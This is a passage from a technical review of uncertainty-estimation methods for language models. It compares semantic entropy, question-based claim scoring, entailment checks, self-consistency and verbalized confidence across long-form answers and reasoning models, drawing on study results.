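In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested question-based scoring on far more material. They gave five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick) 500 prompts for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims, wrote the questions, and labeled each claim by comparing it with the subject's Wikipedia article. The researchers left out subjective claims.

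Question-based scoring used one question per claim, which the model answered six times. The main alternative, a direct check, instead sampled ten more answers to the original prompt and averaged the probability that each one entails the claim, much as LUQ-Atomic does. For a biography with 23 claims, the direct check takes about 11 language model calls and question-based scoring takes about 160.

On biographies, the best question-based score had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65, depending on the model, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for the direct check. On the science and geography prompts, the best question-based score had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.59, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 for the direct check. The best question-based score was usually non-contradiction, the average probability that the first answer and each of the others do not contradict each other. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.63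 on biographies and 0.54 to 0.57 on the other prompts.

The table shows averages over the five models, for claims and for whole sentences.

| Score | Claims, biographies | Claims, science and geography | Sentences, biographies | Sentences, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of answers to questions | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Non-contradiction of answers to questions | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
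| Direct check against other samples | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The gaps between the claim scores are too large to be due to chance, since each AUROC comes from thousands of claims (for Llama, 7,972 from biographies and 9,842 from the other prompts). The direct check's lead isn't due to having more samples either, because its AUROC hardly improved beyond five samples.

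The scores can also be used to edit a text. Dropping the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims raised the accuracy of its biographies from 72% to about 90%. Filtering by question-based scores helped less.

Bouchard and colleagues also report that thresholds transfer well between the two sets of prompts. They measure this with F1, which combines the share of correct claims that a threshold accepts with the share of accepted claims that are correct. For non-contradiction on Llama's claims, F1 was about 0.81 on biographies and 0.84 on the other prompts, whichever set the threshold came from. The thresholds evidently transferred because they rejected almost nothing. Since 69% of the biography claims and 73% of the others were correct, accepting every claim would give F1 of about 0.81 and 0.85.

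### Why a small claim makes a poor question

Bouchard and colleagues attribute the weak results of question-based scoring to the size of the claims. One of their examples is "Katherine Ryan was an actor." A natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. Suppose the six answers are "comedian" three times and "actress", "writer" and "presenter" once each. The semantic entropy is 1.24 nats, although the claim and all six answers are correct. If the answers for a false date of birth split evenly between two years, the entropy would be only 0.69 nats, so the true claim would rank as more doubtful than the false one.

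Other questions about the claim have other faults. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of right answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but it states the claim, so a model that tends to agree could say yes six times whether or not the claim is true. Having several right answers causes the same problem as it did with the fire triangle, but here the scoring procedure creates the question.

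A larger unit can help. The original sentence listed all five professions, so the question could be "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", which has one complete answer. This only partly solves the problem, because a model may leave out a different item each time. If it includes each profession independently with probability 0.8, two lists match only 15% of the time, and strict clustering will put most pairs in separate clusters.

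Farquhar and colleagues did split their text into larger claims. Their biographies had about 62 characters, or roughly ten words, of text per claim, while Bouchard and colleagues' had about four words. Bouchard and colleagues' prompt for splitting texts includes an example in which one phrase about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes three claims: that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969.

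The results for sentences give this defense some support. Moving from claims to sentences raised semantic entropy's average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.66 on biographies and from 0.55 to 0.58 on the other prompts. The direct check's average fell from 0.77 to 0.69 on biographies and from 0.69 to 0.62 on the other prompts. If sentences were just easier to score, both methods should have improved. However, the study used two questions per sentence and one per claim, so the extra question may have produced some of the gain. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that units of the original size might work better, but they did not test them.

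Their version also differs from the original in two ways besides size. It uses one question instead of six, so a badly aimed question determines the whole score. It also compares the answers only with each other, not with the claim. If a biography wrongly called Byrne an architect and all six new answers were "civil engineer", the semantic entropy would be zero and the claim would look reliable.

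Because of these differences, the study is a weak test of the original *Nature* procedure but a better test of how the idea performs on the very small claims that have become common in research on long answers.

### A conflicting result from a closer copy of the original

Semantic entropy did much better as a baseline in *SeSE*, whose researchers followed the original procedure more closely. They used several questions for each claim and included the claim among the answers. They tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on biographies and on paragraphs about obscure subjects from PopQA, a dataset that covers 16 subject areas. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, they labeled 7,407 claims. The AUROCs were:

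| Score | DeepSeek, biographies | DeepSeek, PopQA | Gemini, biographies | Gemini, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Direct check | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| *SeSE* | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The measure in the last row, which gives the paper its name, uses a network that links each claim to the sampled texts that entail it. A claim with few links gets a high uncertainty score. This was the only measure that beat semantic entropy, and the researchers promoting it had little reason to overstate how well semantic entropy performed. Their figures are therefore fairly good evidence that the original procedure can work on newer models and on subjects other than people.

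The larger claims may have helped. The paper's example, a biography of Danny Faure, has about 104 words and 13 claims, or about eight words per claim. The study also used GPT-5 mini to judge entailment, whereas Bouchard and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

The low scores for the direct check in *SeSE* are harder to accept. The check and the best-scoring measure both start from GPT-5 mini's verdicts on which sampled texts support which claims, yet their AUROCs differ by about 0.2. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, the best measures based on similar networks beat the direct check by less than 0.01. Fan and colleagues also found little difference between the two approaches, and their direct check averaged 0.83 on biographies. *SeSE* therefore supports the conclusion that semantic entropy can do well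 more strongly than the conclusion that checking claims against other samples does badly.

The Faure example also contains a mistake in the labeled data. The biography correctly says that he had been minister of finance, but the extracted claim says minister of environment and is labeled false. If the model answered "finance" to a question about this claim, semantic entropy would be high and the test would count that as a detected error, even though the biography was right. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 of their own extracted claims by hand and found only one that misstated the source text, so such errors may be rare.

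### Questions as a supplement to the direct check

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 topics from LongFact, but they did not test semantic entropy. Their closest baseline is the average token entropy of the answers to questions about a claim, which measures uncertainty over wording as well as meaning. The baseline's average AUROC was 0.705 on biographies and 0.600 on LongFact, compared with 0.833 and 0.723 for the direct check. The gap resembles the one Bouchard and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence about semantic entropy because the baseline doesn't cluster the answers.

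*IUQ*, their own method, combines both kinds of evidence. It starts with the share of sampled texts that support a claim. It then asks up to three questions about the claim and has the model estimate how far the new answers contradict what the text has said up to that point. Contradictions count against the claim and, to a lesser degree, against those that follow it. (As printed, the formula gives zero uncertainty to a claim that no sampled text supports, so the code presumably differs.)

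This raised the average AUROC from 0.833 to 0.864 on biographies and from 0.723 to 0.740 on LongFact. The gains are modest, but they suggest that questions can reveal some errors that the sampled texts share. For Byrne, 60% of the texts supported the false profession, but two of the three new answers contradicted it.

Fan and colleagues also compared the new answers with the claims that came after the one being scored, to test whether any measure of contradiction would have helped as much. This did worse than using the earlier claims for every model on biographies and for five of the six on LongFact. The differences were mostly between 0.01 and 0.02, so the results only mildly support their view that models invent details to fit what they have already written.

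### Averaging claims into a score for the whole answer

Bouchard and colleagues also averaged the claim scores within each answer and compared that average with the share of the answer's claims that were correct. The table gives the range of correlations across the five models; a higher correlation is better.

| Score for the whole answer | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of whole answers | 0.31 to 0.47 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
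| Semantic entropy of answers to questions, averaged | 0.37 to 0.56 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Non-contradiction of answers to questions, averaged | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Direct check, averaged | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |

The first row shows the same kind of failure that other researchers found on longer biographies. On the science and geography prompts, clustering whole answers gave almost no information for four of the five models. Those answers averaged 132 to 156 words, compared with 80 to 96 for the biographies, so two samples could differ on more facts.

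Splitting the answers into claims raised semantic entropy's correlation for every model on both sets of prompts. On science and geography it averaged 0.32, slightly above the direct check's 0.27. Non-contradiction was higher, at 0.48. Question-based scoring can therefore be poor at identifying individual false claims but useful for comparing whole answers. This is probably because averaging over 25 or more claims cancels some of the noise from badly aimed questions. Averaging would not cancel the noise if the questions about one subject all tended to have several right answers.

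### Why scores fall outside biographies

The drop in performance outside biographies is separate from the weakness of question-based scoring. It affected other methods too, so it cannot be evidence against semantic entropy in particular. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, every claim-level score, including the direct check and the network measures, had a lower average AUROC on science and geography than on biographies. In *IUQ*, every method did worse on LongFact.

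Label quality could account for part of the drop. Bouchard and colleagues' grader was told to reject any claim containing information missing from the Wikipedia article, even if it was true. By this standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 68.5% of its science and geography claims right, compared with 73.3% in biographies, although the researchers had chosen the subjects with the longest articles. Many of the supposed errors were probably true facts that the article didn't mention. If half of the claims labeled wrong were really true, and the mislabeling was unrelated to the scores, a true AUROC of 0.84 would be measured as 0.67. GPT-4o agreed with the original grader on 89% to 92% of a sample of claims, but this does little to show that the labels were right if both applied the same rule.

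But random labeling mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because they would shrink every method's advantage over guessing by the same proportion. On science and geography, the direct check kept about 70% of the advantage it had on biographies, semantic entropy about half, and verbalized confidence about 86%. Methods that rely on disagreement between samples lost more than the method that asks the model for its confidence, as one would expect if more of the errors were consistent across samples.

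How well known the subjects are may matter more than whether they are people. The science and geography prompts cover only subjects with long Wikipedia articles, and Fan and colleagues describe LongFact's topics as popular and the people in their biographies as lesser known. By contrast, *SeSE* deliberately chose obscure subjects from PopQA, and semantic entropy did slightly better on these than on biographies. Errors on obscure subjects may more often be guesses that vary, while errors on familiar subjects may more often be consistent.

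Another possible explanation for this pattern is that the claim scores, like the graded scores for whole texts, partly reflect how obscure a person is. If so, they would lose much of their advantage on a set where every subject is well documented. Comparing true and false claims within the same biography would help to decide between the two explanations, because those claims all concern the same person.

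## The final answers of reasoning models

Reasoning models also write at length, but most of the text is a chain of reasoning that leads to a short final answer. Researchers usually calculate semantic entropy for these models by sampling several complete chains for one question, discarding the reasoning and clustering the final answers. Two chains that reach 42 by different steps then go into the same cluster, whereas strict clustering of the full worked solutions could separate them.

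### Averaging over chains

Write r for a chain of reasoning and a for a final answer. The probability that the model gives answer a to question x is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Nobody can add up every possible chain, but sampling ten chains and counting their answers estimates the sum. The entropy of the answers has two parts:

$$H(A \mid x) = H(A \mid x, R) + I(A; R \mid x).$$

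The first part is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once a chain is complete, averaged over chains. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which chain the model wrote. Suppose half of a model's chains conclude that the answer is 42 and half that it is 36, and that each chain leaves no uncertainty about its answer. Then the first part is zero and the second is 0.69 nats. The token probabilities of the answer after a single chain would make the model look certain.

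Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared a model that answers questions about images with a reasoning-trained version of it. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the prediction rejection ratio of the answer's mean token entropy was 0.41 for the original model and −0.06 for the reasoning version, slightly worse than rejecting answers at random. They traced the drop to reasoning chains that state the answer before the model gives it. On a set of general questions about images, they masked every mention of the predicted answer in the chain and recalculated the answer's probability. The ratio for that probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

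The discrete version of semantic entropy is the safer choice for reasoning models. The standard version weights each answer by its token probabilities, which in these models mostly reflect the reasoning chain before the answer. If the probabilities are all close to 1, the weights are nearly equal and the two versions give nearly the same score. Ciosek and colleagues' method of using a single answer's probability to limit the entropy also fails, because the next chain can still reach a different answer even when the first chain's answer has a probability of 0.99.

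### The same counts as self-consistency

Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common one. When the final answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, discrete semantic entropy uses the same counts, but it depends on every cluster of matching answers, not just the largest.

| Clusters among ten final answers | Self-consistency | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
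|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The first two questions are equally uncertain by self-consistency, but the second is much more uncertain by semantic entropy. The two scores rank the second and third questions in opposite orders. It isn't obvious which score is better. Four different minority answers may mean that the problem is hard, but they may also be unrelated slips, in which case the majority answer is safer than a majority answer with a single rival at 40%.

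With only a few samples, semantic entropy and self-consistency rank questions almost identically. With two or three samples, the rankings are the same, so the AUROCs are too. With four or five, entropy separates some questions that self-consistency ties, but the two never put questions in opposite orders. Opposite orders first become possible with six samples, because a 3–3 split has lower entropy than a 4–1–1 split but also lower self-consistency.

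### Agreement and stated confidence on 17 tasks

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested self-consistency and verbalized confidence on the reasoning models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They did not test semantic entropy. Self-consistency is closely related to it, but the self-consistency results apply directly to semantic entropy only with two chains, where the two scores rank questions identically.

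The 17 tasks covered mathematics, other sciences and the humanities, which here include law and business. For each question, the researchers sampled ten chains and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. The model stated its confidence on a scale up to 100, and they averaged this over the chains that gave the majority answer. They also tested a combined score, the plain average of self-consistency and verbalized confidence. The AUROCs were:

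| Score | Chains | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, the combined score with two chains beat both verbalized confidence and self-consistency with eight. Verbalized confidence beat self-consistency in all three areas, but not on every task. With eight chains, self-consistency led by 0.900 to 0.817 on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and by 0.668 to 0.594 on law. It was also slightly ahead on physics and engineering. The combined score with two chains fell just short of the best eight-chain score on AIME, law and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science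 questions. The AIME figures come from only 60 problems.

Ties probably explain much of the gain from combining. With two chains, self-consistency can take only two values. If a is the share of correct answers on which the chains agree, and b is the same share for wrong answers, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}.$$

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the AUROC is 0.70, about what self-consistency reached in mathematics with two chains. Of the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, 44% are ties, which each count as half. If verbalized confidence put three quarters of the tied pairs in the right order, the AUROC would rise to 0.81. A low AUROC from two chains is therefore partly due to the coarseness of the score.

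Del and colleagues also compared long and short reasoning in the same model, gpt-oss-20b, on mathematics, physics and psychology. For the same number of tokens, self-consistency predicted errors markedly less well after long reasoning than after short, while verbalized confidence remained strong. Some of the drop in self-consistency's performance comes from having fewer samples, because one long chain uses as many tokens as several short ones. The model may also get different questions wrong in the two settings, if long reasoning corrects the easier mistakes.

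### Semantic entropy on reasoning models

Semantic entropy itself did badly in a test by Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*. They sampled five reasoning chains per question at temperature 1 from each of five reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and applied every score in the table to the final answers alone. SINdex, another score in the table, clusters the answers by their embeddings and uses each cluster's share of the samples, reducing that share if the answers in the cluster are not very similar. If the answers within each cluster are identical, SINdex works like discrete semantic entropy. The table gives mean AUROCs over the five models.

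| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Length-normalized entropy | SINdex |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.543 | 0.523 | 0.756 |
| TriviaQA | 0.618 | 0.524 | 0.816 |
| NQ-Open | 0.511 | 0.545 | 0.708 |
| SQuAD, with passages | 0.707 | 0.646 | 0.742 |

SINdex predicted errors well, so the spread of the final answers contained information about them. Semantic entropy must have lost this information through the token probabilities, the entailment model or both. Length-normalized entropy, which relies on token probabilities, was close to guessing on three datasets, as Welch and colleagues' findings would suggest. The final answers could also be long enough to cause clustering problems, so Wang and colleagues adjusted SINdex's similarity threshold.

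Wang and colleagues could not run semantic entropy on the full DeepSeek-R1 because its interface does not provide token probabilities. The discrete version would have worked because it does not need them. SINdex, which does not need them either, scored between 0.66 and 0.88 on that model.

Writing out the reasoning does not always make semantic entropy worse at predicting errors. When Wang and colleagues told Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary chat model, to think step by step, semantic entropy's AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.07 on the three datasets without passages but fell from 0.86 to 0.77 on SQuAD.

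Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*. They calculated the entropy of five final answers, which is discrete semantic entropy when the answers are short. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the AUROC was 0.82 for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3 32B, 0.76 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.69 for gpt-oss-20b.

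These figures are not comparable with the others because Chaudhury and colleagues called a question unreliable if any of the five samples was wrong. If a problem has one right answer, any disagreement means at least one sample is wrong, so every question with nonzero entropy is labelled unreliable. The AUROC is then 1 − b/2, where b is the share of unreliable questions on which all five samples gave the same wrong answer.

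Solving for b gives a rough estimate of how common consistent errors were. On MATH-500, the estimate is 37% for Claude and Qwen, 48% for DeepSeek R1 and 61% for gpt-oss-20b. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, it is 1% to 2% for Claude and Qwen, 8% for gpt-oss-20b and 20% for DeepSeek R1. The MATH-500 estimates may be too high. If the entropy calculation treated equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5 as different but the grader accepted both, that mismatch would account for some of the lost AUROC.

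### Alternatives considered and dropped inside one chain

Del and colleagues suggest that agreement might become less informative because a long chain can try several answers and reject all but one. The disagreement that would appear between short chains then happens inside a single chain, where counting final answers cannot detect it.

A model might answer 42 in 60% of short chains and 36 in the other 40%. With more room to reason, it might try both answers in each chain, check them, and nearly always settle on 42. The disagreement then almost disappears, whether or not 42 is right. The effect on AUROC depends on how good the checks are. If they usually lead to the right answer, the sampled answers will become nearly unanimous on questions the model gets right but stay scattered on many of those it still gets wrong, and semantic entropy will predict errors better.

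The comparison of long and short reasoning in gpt-oss-20b supports the idea that long chains hide disagreement, although the problems with sample budget and question difficulty weaken this evidence. The good performance of verbalized confidence after one chain also supports the idea, because a model that has just compared several answers can base its stated confidence on that comparison.

Welch and colleagues' results point the other way. They measured self-consistency with ten samples on four image datasets, and its prediction rejection ratio was higher for the reasoning-trained model on three of them:

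| Dataset | Ordinary model | Reasoning-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.345 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) | 0.107 | 0.455 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.436 | 0.502 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cats and dogs) | 0.525 | 0.223 |

The two models may have used different sampling settings, but telling the ordinary model to reason also raised the MathVista ratio, to 0.684. The reasoning-trained model was more accurate than the ordinary one on the first three datasets and slightly less accurate on the pets dataset. This fits the idea that extra reasoning makes agreement more informative when it leads to the right answer, and less informative otherwise.

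One component of Wang and colleagues' detector roughly measures dropped alternatives by counting the names of people, places and other entities that appear in the full chain but not in a summary of the steps that led to the answer. On HotpotQA, this count predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.57. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because many of those names may have been background rather than rejected answers.

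### Reinforcement learning and the spread of answers

The other proposed cause is training. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when its final answer matches a known solution. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared models before and after such training. It sampled 32 responses per mathematics problem and calculated the entropy of the extracted answers, which is in effect their discrete semantic entropy. Entropy fell in every comparison. For ProRL, a model given prolonged training of this kind, average entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. For DAPO-32B, entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61 and accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%.

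In both models, the average token entropy of the reasoning chains rose while their final answers converged, so token entropy does not indicate how much the answers vary.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) explains how the training can also affect questions the model cannot solve. In a common algorithm, GRPO, the model writes several responses to each question, for example eight, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, the question has no influence on the update. A model that solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts will get all eight wrong 88% of the time. Easier questions therefore have the most influence on training, and the changes they cause can make rare correct answers to hard questions even rarer. After Kim and colleagues trained a small Qwen model, it no longer solved 16.7% of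 the test problems it had previously solved in one to four of 256 attempts.

Answer entropy also fell on problems the model had never solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the same effect, in which a loss of diversity on solved questions carries over to unsolved ones. Lower entropy on these problems harms error detection, because when a model hardly ever finds the right answer, the answer it converges on is almost always wrong.

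However, a lower average entropy does not by itself make errors harder to predict. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy may fall because the model eliminates errors or because it loses valid ways to solve a problem, and that the size of the fall doesn't show which. Suppose that before training the samples agree on 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The formula for a score with two values then gives an AUROC of 0.65. If training raises agreement on correct answers to 80% and leaves agreement on wrong ones at 10%, the AUROC rises to 0.85. If agreement on wrong answers climbs to 70% instead, the AUROC falls to 0.55. Agreement increases in both cases, so they can't be distinguished by the average entropy over right and wrong answers together, which is what *The Invisible Leash* reports.

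Del and colleagues' results offer a less direct test. This kind of training relies heavily on mathematics, so it should weaken self-consistency most there. On the two larger mathematics tasks, self-consistency with eight chains had an average AUROC of 0.742, below the 0.755 for other sciences. Verbalized confidence outperformed it by 0.07 on those two tasks, compared with 0.03 in other sciences and 0.01 in the humanities. Self-consistency had its highest average AUROC in mathematics only when the 60 AIME problems were included.

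The clearest example is Qwen3 on the school math problems in GSM8K. Self-consistency scored 0.570 with two chains and only 0.597 with eight, while verbalized confidence reached 0.777. Extra samples help little when the model repeats most of its errors. But mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because a model that consistently gives the right answer would be marked wrong each time.

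AIME is the main counterexample, because it is also mathematics but self-consistency did better there than on any other task. This may be because an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so two reasoning chains that go wrong in different ways will rarely agree by accident.

Some developers use semantic entropy during training, giving less weight to questions on which it is high. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) argues that this makes the model's responses less varied and discards questions from which the model could learn a lot. The paper studies how well such methods train a model, not how well semantic entropy detects errors afterwards. But if this training makes a model's answers agree without making them correct, semantic entropy will be less useful for detecting that model's errors.

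### Using the reasoning as well as the answer

Discarding the chains also removes any evidence that two of them reached the same answer for incompatible reasons. Wang and colleagues' detector, RACE, is designed to use this evidence. A small model first reduces each chain to its essential steps. An entailment model then estimates how far the other chains contradict each step of the main one. RACE adds this estimate to SINdex and two other scores. Over the five reasoning models, the mean AUROC rose from 0.756 with SINdex alone to 0.790 with RACE on HotpotQA, and from 0.708 to 0.761 on NQ-Open.

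Reducing the reasoning chains to their essential steps improved error prediction. On HotpotQA, contradictions between the reduced chains predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80, about as well as SINdex did from the answers. A simpler version that compared the original chains reached only 0.58 to 0.66, probably because those chains contain so many false starts. However, ordinary semantic entropy outperformed RACE for QwQ-32B on SQuAD, with an AUROC of 0.803 compared with 0.774.

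Chaudhury and colleagues have the model compare its own solutions in pairs and measure how much the resulting ranking changes between trials. In their example, five solutions all give the same wrong answer, so the entropy is zero, but the solution ranked first in one trial is ranked last in another. Adding this instability to answer entropy raised the AUROC on MATH-500 by 0.02 to 0.04 for all five of their models. Under their labels, entropy already ranked every question with disagreement above every reliable one, so the gain must come from distinguishing consistent errors from correct answers, which semantic entropy cannot do. The method did not help on HotpotQA, where the questions depend more on recalling facts and the model's rankings carried little information.

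In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state an uncertainty that matches a score based on the spread of its sampled answers. After training, the model needs only one chain to give this estimate. On new questions from the two trivia datasets used in training, the AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.662 for the untrained model when it reasoned about its confidence. Most of this advantage disappeared on GSM8K, a different kind of task, where the figures were 0.667 and 0.622.

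*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) tracks entropy through a single reasoning chain. After each step, the model completes the solution five times, and the method calculates the entropy of the five answers. If the cluster sizes are 2–1–1–1 after the first step, then 3–1–1, 4–1 and finally 5, the entropy falls from 1.33 to 0.95, 0.50 and 0. If the third set were 2–2–1 instead, the entropy would rise from 0.95 to 1.05, so the method would flag the chain.

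On 300 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 68.8% of the chains with steadily falling entropy and 46.8% of the others. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness. Chains with steadily falling entropy produced 80% of the correct answers but also 62% of the wrong ones, so the AUROC, by the same formula as before, is only 0.59. For Zhao's larger runs, it is about 0.63 on the full GSM8K test and 0.64 on MATH-500. The model's overall accuracy on GSM8K was 63% in the small run but about 90% in the full one, too big a difference for chance, so something in the set-up must have changed.

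The method uses about 1,500 tokens per question, an eighth as many as voting over 40 chains. Zhao acknowledges that voting over three or five chains can be slightly more accurate when both methods answer the same share of questions. Preferring shorter chains, which requires no extra computation, did about as well over all cut-offs in the small run. Zhao tested ordinary chat models, whose solutions mostly proceed step by step. Reasoning models often abandon one approach and try another, so their entropy could rise in the middle of a chain that ends with the right answer.
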